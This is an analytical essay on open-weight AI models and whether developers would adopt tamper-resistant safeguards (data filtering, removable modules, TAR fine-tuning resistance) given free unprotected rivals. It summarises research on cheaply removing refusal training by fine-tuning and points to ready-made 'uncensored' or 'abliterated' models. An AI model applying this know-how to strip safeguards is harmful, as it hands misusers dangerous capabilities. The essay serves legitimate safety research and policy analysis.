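# Would developers ship tamper-resistant open-weight AI models while unprotected rivals are free?

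## Open weights, removable safeguards and the case against protecting them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on a very large body of data, and together they determine how the model responds to any input. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. The finished weights are free to download, but the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

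Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Most developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code, and some attach a restrictive license. The weights matter most for safeguards, because they are all anyone needs to change the model.

The usual way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. Each example shifts the weights slightly toward producing the kind of answer the trainer wants. A hospital can fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a law firm on its own drafts, without sending confidential files to anyone else's server. The same procedure works as well on a few hundred examples of a model answering dangerous questions.

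### What a download leaves behind

Someone who uses a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, has no access to the weights. Requests go to the company's server, where separate filter programs can screen each request before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. The company can also log use, check who its customers are and close accounts. These safeguards are not in the weights, so they don't come with a download. A developer may publish a filter next to an open-weight model, and a careful business may well install it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

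Testers already assume that misusers will run open-weight models without safeguards. For the safety index described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally with no safety filters, reasoning that a motivated misuser would access them in these ways.

A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everybody. It could not have done that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of that model a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but the copies on other people's disks remain.

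Refusal training does come with the weights. Before release, developers fine-tune a model on examples of harmful requests and polite refusals until it declines such requests by itself. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact, because the model learned most of it in an earlier, much longer stage of training. A second round of fine-tuning, on examples of answering harmful requests, can therefore bring the answers back.

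Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes very little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the main experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, using a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that retraining on even harmless data can weaken refusals, so a customer with no bad intentions may remove a safeguard without noticing. The $200 figure is for an old model with 70 billion parameters, and retraining one with trillions takes far more hardware. But many people who want to misuse a model don't need to retrain one themselves. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from around the end of 2025, told his audience to search Hugging Face,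 the main site for sharing models, for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search turned up some 7,000 models that other people had already altered to remove their safeguards.

Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, and Zhan and colleagues used one of these services to remove a model's refusals. But the company can monitor the service, restrict it or shut it down.

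Developers of open-weight models can go further than refusal training by using knowledge removal or fine-tuning resistance. Knowledge removal leaves the model without a dangerous skill or body of knowledge, usually because the developer filtered its training data. Fine-tuning resistance keeps the model general but makes harmful retraining slow, costly or self-defeating. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the job onerous. Protection therefore raises the circumvention cost, which is the money, data and skill someone needs to restore what the developer took away. An open-weight release with either kind of protection is a protected release, while an unprotected model has refusal training at most.

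An "unprotected" model may therefore still refuse a plainly dangerous request, as may Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's and those of the French company Mistral. But their developers did not, in general, build them to keep refusing after someone retrains them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has an indicator for tamper-resistant safeguards. Its survey, from the period when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were current, included seven companies that had published weights for at least one model: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. All seven received the entry "No tamper-resistant safeguards". The survey did not include Mistral, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the company's published safety framework covered only input moderation, which is a removable filter.

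The institute's evidence for this indicator is mostly a link to each model's download page, so "none announced" may be the fairest reading. The indicator also seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists gpt-oss among the releases where a developer did use some techniques against tampering. The two may measure different things, since a developer can filter training data without adding any resistance to fine-tuning. Still, all seven entries are identical, which is strong evidence of what was normal in 2025.

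### The market in late 2026

Chinese companies lead the open-weight market. The main ones are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, the largest share of any country. According to the same report, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants in March 2026 than Google's and Meta's combined. A variant is usually a fine-tune, so the number of variants is a fair sign of how much people value being able to retrain a model.

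The strongest open-weight model at the start of December is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). When Moonshot announced it on October 23, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. The model is also a partial exception to the rule about protection, because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data.

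American and European developers also release open-weight models. Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo on December 1, and its announcement compares the model with open-weight rivals on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks, Ergo 74.2%, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 69.5% and Mistral Large 4 59.1%. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, solved 71.3%.

That last comparison makes the open models look better than they are. On a set of Amazon's own engineering tasks, which the company keeps out of training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, against 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, found that open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average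 lag since January 2026 at four months. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured that gap with a different index and named GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Half a year is a reasonable summary, though the gap is longer on tests nobody could have trained for.

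For a developer deciding whether to protect a model, the gap to the next open model matters more than the gap to the best closed models, and it is often small. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a market far more crowded than the closed one, which has four substantial suppliers. It also describes adoption of open models as concentrated on very few of the competitors. If one company falls behind, several others are ready to take its place.

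### The argument from free rivals

Out of this market comes an argument that no developer will protect its open-weight models alone, and that it would do little good if one did. Parts of it turn up in many discussions of open models. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Protection makes a model worse or dearer for legitimate users.
2. Customers who lose by it will switch, because comparable unprotected models are free.
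3. The developer gains nothing that outweighs the loss.
4. One protected release does not reduce danger, because attackers switch too.

The argument concludes that protection will appear only if developers coordinate or a law requires it, and that it will matter only under the same conditions. The first claim depends on the first three premises together, so refuting any one of them breaks the argument for it. The second claim depends only on the fourth premise.

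Premise 1 is easiest to see with filtered data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that removing harmful examples from the training data may also affect beneficial capabilities. This is a particular problem for hacking, because people who defend computer systems need much the same knowledge as people who attack them. Filtering and testing also cost money. The clearest way to refute the premise would be to train two large models alike, except that only one is protected. If the protected model did everything its legitimate users want equally well, was as easy to fine-tune for ordinary purposes and cost about the same to make, the premise would be false for that method. It could easily be false for one danger and true for another, since few customers have a use for knowing how to enhance a virus, while a great many have a use for knowing how software breaks.

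Premise 2 rests on how easily customers can leave. A customer who runs a model on its own machines can download another one, with no contract to end. Amazon reports hearing from customers that open weights give them control, whether they want to run the model on their own hardware or customize it with their own data. If customers choose open weights for that control, a safeguard that interferes with retraining takes some of it away. The premise would be weaker if usage figures showed a protected release keeping its customers, if few customers ever needed the missing skill, or if price, speed, license terms or a model's country of origin mattered more to them than the protection. The premise also requires the unprotected rival to be "comparable", because a customer who can only switch to a clearly weaker model may put up with some inconvenience.

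Premise 3 depends on why companies give weights away. Webster says open release attracts attention to Chinese developers, which helps startups find investors and staff, and that Alibaba hopes people who build on Qwen will buy its cloud services. Companies short of chips also get their models into use without having to serve every user themselves. Nearly all of these benefits depend on wide adoption, so a safeguard that drives users away weakens the reason for the release, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on strangers. The premise would be weakened by a developer that repeatedly protects its models without being compelled to, at a real disadvantage to itself, and can say what it gets in return, which might be less exposure to lawsuits, better relations with a government, or buyers who ask for protection. A safeguard that brings its developer no disadvantage is evidence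 against premise 1, but leaves open whether any developer would accept one that does.

Premise 4 is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models already make possible. As Özcan and colleagues observe, a model that one company considers too dangerous to release openly can come out from another with minimal evaluation. Once an unprotected model with the same dangerous ability is on the internet, protecting the next one does not hinder an attacker who knows where to look. The premise fails if the protected model is so far ahead of its unprotected rivals at the dangerous task that the attacker cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Even a lead of some months might be useful if defenders use the time. The premise also partly fails if many would-be attackers never switch to an unprotected model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grants that many users lack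 the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, though it focuses on the highly motivated few who have both. It also notes that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in total risk, even while each developer truthfully says that its own model changed little.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if an agreement or a law could reach enough of the developers who matter. Weights cross borders freely, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives as one reason to treat the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest between countries. Casper ended his talk by calling for a collective effort, but neither source goes as far as the argument. Both also discuss curating the training data to make a model harder to misuse, which a developer can do without waiting for others to agree.

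Either half of the conclusion can be true without the other, and the remedy depends on which one is. If developers lose business by protecting their models but attackers do not simply switch to unprotected ones, protection is useful and undersupplied, which is the usual case for a law. If attackers do switch but developers find protection worth having, protected models will appear without any prompting, but they will change little until every developer of a capable model protects it.

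## What protection means, how well it holds and what it costs

The first premise in the argument from free rivals is that protection makes a model worse or more expensive for its legitimate users. This is close to false for one kind of protection, at least in biology, and plainly true for another.

### Missing knowledge and resistant weights

Suppose a developer does not want its open-weight model to help anyone make a virus more contagious. Its weakest option is to forbid this in the license. A license doesn't change the model, and someone planning a pandemic is unlikely to comply with it. Casper and colleagues accordingly list usage policies as a nontechnical approach, separate from safeguards that act on the model. Refusal training does act on the model, but it leaves the knowledge of virology in the weights.

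A developer can keep knowledge out of a released model either by never training it on the relevant text, or by collecting the knowledge in one part of the network and deleting that part before release. Anyone who wants to restore the knowledge has to train the model on it, and needs the material to do so.

To make a model resist fine-tuning, the developer adjusts its weights after it has already trained on everything. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such methods by how they defeat harmful retraining. "Anchoring" methods block the harmful learning, while "self-destruction" methods allow it but tie it to a collapse in general ability. An attacker may well get a self-destructing model to stop refusing, but the model will then be too damaged to be useful.

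*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) formally defines tamper resistance. A model gets one score for safety and another for general capability. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. The attacker has the weights and can change them at will, but has limited computing power, enough for perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.) The definition excludes attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model instead.

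A model whose developer never taught it any virology is a hard case for the definition. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get superb resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, so they also ask for a high capability score. Judged by results, a model that lacks only virology is tamper-resistant, because it is useful for nearly everything else and a few thousand steps of retraining may not give it expert knowledge of virology.

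Judged by mechanism, the answer could also be no, because the weights contain no safeguard to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates "ignorance-based" safeguards from those that rely on refusal, and tests only models that refuse. The distinction matters in practice because a little retraining data may recover a lot of knowledge that is present but suppressed, whereas an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model lacks.

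Defining protection by results seems more useful here, since circumvention cost is also a matter of results. But many small, old models also lack virology knowledge, and nobody would call them protected. A released model should therefore count as protected if it lacks a skill that the same model would have had if trained without the precaution.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of knowledge removal, and it comes close to the experiment that would settle premise 1. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group, worked with UK AISI to train several models the same way, except that they filtered the training data for some of them. They studied "proxy" knowledge rather than real weapons knowledge. This was expert-level biology close to the dangerous material but fairly harmless in itself, and they measured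 it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. For the first, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the proxy topics and kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. A simple text search then checks every training document against the list. About 92% of documents contain too few blocked terms to be flagged and go straight into the training set. The rest go to the second stage, a small classifier they trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples. It estimates how likely a document is to contain proxy knowledge, and the pipeline drops the document if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document flagged in the first stage.

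The filter has two stages because a blocklist alone is imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The classifier restores some of those irrelevant documents, and it takes little compute because it runs only on the 8% of documents that the blocklist flags.

They then trained filtered and unfiltered models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so the models differed only in what their training text contained. The version of the filter that used the most computing added 0.83% to the computing needed for training, and a version that used the classifier only in the last phase added 0.61%. Roughly half of the 0.83% went on generating extra examples for the classifier to learn from. The percentage could well be smaller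 for a big commercial model, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model.

On four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.05%. The four filtered versions averaged between 55.53% and 57.88%, and three of them scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. Nearly all of the best version's gain comes from a single test, in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage, so it doesn't show that filtering makes a model more capable in general. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, a few of them biological, all four filtered versions scored slightly lower, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. These results suggest that filtering had almost no effect on general ability, for models of this size and on these tests.

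The proxy knowledge largely disappeared. On the harder form of WMDP-Bio, where the model cannot compare the possible answers, scores fell from 36% to around 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the ordinary multiple-choice form, they fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those cover only the harmless proxy, but such material may not stay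 expensive.

A long run of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the proxy topics either. A business such as a bank can therefore adapt a filtered model to its own documents without accidentally undoing the protection. The Wikipedia fine-tuning did, however, quickly undo circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity whenever a dangerous topic comes up.

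A large weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still reason about the missing facts if somebody puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover much of what its developer left out. The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could find the same pages, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact on a single page, but less convincing for a project that needs hundreds of facts. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do and suspect that the same holds for models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

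The hole also makes filtering less of a burden for legitimate users. A hospital that needs the model to read virology papers can put them in the prompt.

### Who pays for a filter

None of the general tests can detect what a biologist loses through filtering. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that there is no apparent loss outside biology. A random sample of their blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies", "virological surveillance" and "microcephaly". The strict version of the filter removes any document with two such terms, whether it describes a weapon or a vaccination campaign.

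A biologist cannot easily restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues used published scientific papers for their harmful retraining. A vaccine laboratory adapting a model to the literature of its field would use much the same material, and the weights respond in the same way whoever does the training. Within the protected domain, the 10,000 steps therefore measure how much knowledge removal hinders a legitimate virologist as well as an attacker.

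How many customers this affects depends on the domain. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. They regard hacking as an open question because it overlaps with defense. They also mention that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, a commercial-scale model, didn't work, so success in biology may depend on details of the method.

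The 0.83% leaves out some of the developer's costs too. O'Brien and colleagues started with papers that experts had already sorted, and a company that wants to protect a new domain would first have to pay for that sorting. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. The figure also assumes that the developer needs only one model, without the skill. A company that also wants an unfiltered version, for its own paid service or for customers it has vetted, needs a second full training run.

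### Removable modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method from July 2026, is meant to reduce this last cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains one model from which the developer can later remove chosen areas of knowledge. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two work at Anthropic.

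An ordinary language model has many layers, each with a large block of artificial neurons that processes what comes from the layer below. GRAM adds a few much smaller blocks, called modules, alongside the large one in every layer. Each module belongs to one sensitive domain, such as virology. When the model trains on general text, the large block learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, the large block and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, but training always updates the module and updates the rest of the network only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Virology knowledge therefore accumulates mainly in its module. On a fraction of the general text, the method also switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

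After training, the developer can delete any module, which removes the knowledge stored in it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that one training run with four modules gives sixteen possible models. A developer of open-weight models could publish the version without the virology module and keep the complete one on its own servers.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, with certain story topics standing in for dangerous knowledge. They score performance as the share of the full training computation that an ordinary model would need to do equally well. On general material GRAM scored 0.94, matching an ordinary model stopped 6% early in training, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On topics it was supposed to keep, GRAM scored 0.95. On one deleted topic it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering.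 When the researchers used more topics and split the data differently, scores on general material fell to around 0.88.

A larger experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four realistic domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. Deleting a module again removed about as much knowledge as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. GRAM also did far better than filtering when only part of the sensitive text was labeled, which is encouraging because labels for internet text will always have gaps and errors.

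In a third set of experiments, the team trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject but stayed close to them on everything else, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. This is the best available evidence that the performance ordinary users lose to knowledge removal will not grow as models get bigger, but the largest model tested was less than a five-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.

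GRAM cost a fifth as much as training five separately filtered models. This saves money for a company that wants to publish a safe version and sell a complete one, but not for a company that wants only one filtered model.

The evidence on GRAM's durability is thinner than the evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and found that GRAM held up about as well as filtering. They expect an attacker with many more tokens to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. The experiments measured how well the models predict text rather than how well they perform tasks. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate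 them. Still, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work in a July statement from Anthropic as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), which appeared a month before GRAM, objects to modular designs in general on the grounds that holding back some of the parameters to control access defeats the purpose of an open release. The objection has some force for customers who chose open weights to get the whole model. But a filtered model has the same gap, and no module exists to fill it. A vetted laboratory is surely better off with a modular model, because the developer can supply the missing module under contract.

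### Training against a simulated attacker

Fine-tuning resistance may offer more than knowledge removal does, because a developer could apply it to a finished model without a new training run. Later researchers keep comparing their own methods with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. TAR subjects the model to many small attacks during training and rewards weights on which the attacks fail.

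They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it so that dangerous text set off only random noise inside the network. That safeguard is easy to undo by itself. The main loop then makes it stick:

1. Take a temporary copy of the model and retrain it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Test the copy on dangerous text it has not seen, and work out which change to the weights would leave it more uncertain about what comes next.
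3. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that keeps its handling of harmless text as it was.
4. Throw the copy away and start again, 750 times in all.

In symbols, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

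Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over different attacks. The loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are still uncertain, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the unattacked model still does well on harmless text. The two $\lambda$ values weight these goals, and Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance four times the weight of retention.

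The second step aims at uncertainty because maximizing the attacker's error gave only brief protection. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty produced a long plateau during which the attacker made no progress.

They protected the model separately in three domains, then ran 28 different retraining attacks on each version. All scores are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests where guessing gives 25%.

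| Protected domain | General score without TAR | General score with TAR | Dangerous-topic score without TAR | With TAR | With TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.9 | 70.5 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

TAR's achievement was its scores after the attacks, shown in the last column. Other methods that started near 30 in biology ended between 57 and 60 after the same attacks. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to make the model keep refusing harmful requests, attacks still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

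The protection lowered general scores by 10 to 12 points. Tamirisa and colleagues call this a modest trade-off, which seems generous. Guessing already scores 25, so the version with biology protection lost nearly 30% of the model's score above guessing, enough for a customer to notice. The developer can turn the protection down. With equal weight on both goals, the general score recovered to 62.5, but the dangerous score after attacks rose to 40.8.

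Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. After training on economics texts, the model with biology protection improved from 56.7% to 64.2% on economics questions and regained no dangerous biology knowledge. The version with cybersecurity protection improved from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its score on dangerous cybersecurity knowledge rose by about one point. These figures compare each protected model before and after training, so they don't show whether it learned as much economics as an unprotected one would have. TAR blocks legitimate fine-tuning inside the protected domain by design, for the same reason that filtering does: a security company's training data looks a lot like an attacker's.

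TAR also takes a lot of computation to apply. Producing 750 steps of actual improvement took about 48,000 steps of simulated attacks alone, and the researchers needed eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia processors for a model that is tiny by late-2026 standards. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate.

### What became of fine-tuning resistance

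Later work found that many defenses of this kind were weaker than first reported. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed lasts only several hundred steps.

Every team had tested its own method in its own way, which was part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues published TamperBench in February 2026 to standardize the testing. They ran nine tampering tests on 21 open-weight models and tuned each test to each model. They counted a tampered model only if it kept at least 90% of its general ability, because a model that agrees to harmful requests but is too damaged to help with them isn't dangerous. They scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help).

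All 21 models ended above 0.74 on their worst test. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defense, and they did not do much better than the plain version, which reached 0.88. TAR did best of the five, with a worst result 0.12 lower than the plain version's. CRL, which reshapes how the model represents harmful requests internally, was next at 0.87, almost the same as with no defense, though it held up somewhat better under harmless retraining. The other three defenses brought no general improvement.

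TAR protected better than CRL but also damaged the model more. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, while the undefended model and the CRL model both scored about 0.45. About 8 of the 27 lost points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. TAR therefore gave some protection but removed more than half of the model's score, while CRL left the score almost unchanged but protected against very little.

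Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to three models. Two left the Llama models with almost no general ability and still easy to misuse. TAR helped a little on one model and not at all on the other two. Careful tuning reduced the loss of general ability in most cases. Booster, for example, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's general ability by 14 points with its standard settings and by 8 with tuned ones. But no defense withstood the tests at full strength.

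TamperBench did not test filtering, so these results do not count against it. They come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion had similar results.

Fine-tuning resistance may come to require less computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces TAR's heavy use of computation to its simulating a new attack for every improvement, which becomes impractical once the simulated attacks are long enough to be realistic. PATCHER, the method the paper proposes, simulates one long attack and reuses the result for many improvements. In its main tests, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, harmful requests succeeded 18% of the time after retraining on one dataset, compared with 56% for ordinary safety training, but on another dataset the figures were 71% and 76%. The model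 remained useful and easy to fine-tune. As of 2026, fine-tuning resistance still requires too much computation to ship, but that might change if the better result holds for large models and in tests by other people.

### The price of each kind

Premise 1 therefore fails for most customers of a model trained on filtered biology data. A software company or a bank would lose nothing that anyone has measured, and the developer would pay under 1% more for computing. The premise holds for the minority of customers who work in the protected field. It may hold for many more if that field is hacking, which is large and where nobody has shown that harmful knowledge can be cleanly separated from the rest. With TAR-type fine-tuning resistance, the premise holds for everyone.

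Most of the gaps in the table are in the last two columns. Researchers have extensively tested whether attackers can retrain protected models, but have hardly tested what happens when legitimate specialists try to retrain them.

| Type of protection | Training cost to the developer | General ability lost | Legitimate fine-tuning lost outside the protected domain | Legitimate fine-tuning lost inside it |
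|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removal by filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.61–0.83% more computing; a second full training run if the developer also wants an unfiltered model | About none: from 0.5 points lost to 1.8 gained on the average of four tests | No loss reported; harmless retraining does not undo the protection | Heavy: biology papers taught the models little in 10,000 steps |
| Knowledge removal by deleting modules (Roland and colleagues) | One training run in place of five | Small: equal to stopping training 6% early in the main test on stories | Not measured | Probably as heavy as with filtering, unless the developer supplies the module |
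| Fine-tuning resistance by TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues) | No new training run, but 64 simulated attack steps for each step of improvement | 10–12 points on MMLU; about 27 on MMLU-Pro | Partial at most: economics scores still rose by 5 to 8 points | Blocked by design |

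## Which customers would leave for an unprotected model

Most customers seem to lose nothing when a developer filters biology out of the training data, so they would have no reason to leave over that protection. The second premise is that the customers who do lose something will switch to a free unprotected model.

### How quickly users move

Users of open models have changed their favorites several times in three years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and worked out which ones people chose as the base for new fine-tunes and other adaptations. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta's Llama reached 44% in August 2024 but had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% to 69% in the two years to February 2026.

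Everyday use can shift even faster. OpenRouter passes requests on to many different models, so its users can switch models by editing a line of code. Llama's share of open-model traffic there fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Lambert and Brand saw figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, so Llama may have kept a small share. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model had 27% of that traffic.

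Customers who already have a working product switch models more slowly. Shares of new fine-tunes show where new projects start, but an existing project may keep its model for years. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was released in July 2024 and was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million total downloads. Download counts are a rough measure, though, because automated software tests inflate them, and a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds only one download.

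The counts also mostly describe small models, whose misuse rarely worries anyone. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek, not Qwen, leads with 47% of downloads. Qwen's 69% is therefore weak evidence about what customers of a very large model, such as Kimi K3, would do.

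Users didn't make these moves to avoid protection, since hardly any of the models had it. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success to its permissive license and range of sizes, and observe that users of open models go to the best one by default. But the record shows that a developer whose model becomes slightly less attractive can lose most of its new users within a year or two. Whether protection makes a model less attractive depends on what its users want from it.

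### Fine-tuning, freedom and the missing subject

Discussions of open models often conflate three preferences. Some customers want to fine-tune the model, some object on principle to a developer restricting what they can do with it, and some need knowledge that the developer removed. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts has only the first preference, and a model without virology knowledge fully satisfies it.

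Many people fine-tune models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen by the summer of 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November the count for Qwen had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000, so the company probably counts more kinds of variant or looks beyond Hugging Face. But 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, on the summer report, reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

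Surveys also cover businesses that may never upload anything. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their software. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 51% of those had one in production. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 18% of open-model users named fine-tuning or customizing as something they found hard. Most of them had presumably tried it, and others did so without trouble, so the share who fine-tune is probably higher than 18%. Fine-tuning resistance would annoy developers who fine-tune, some of whom already find it hard.

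The argument most needs data on what businesses fine-tune models for, but no large survey seems to have asked them. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) gathers several examples from press reports. The programming tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey have models built on Moonshot's Kimi. Thomson Reuters has an in-house model descended from Qwen, Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and DoorDash uses Kimi for code. Knowledge of dangerous biology is irrelevant to all five. Hacking knowledge matters more for Cursor and DoorDash, since programmers have security holes to fix.

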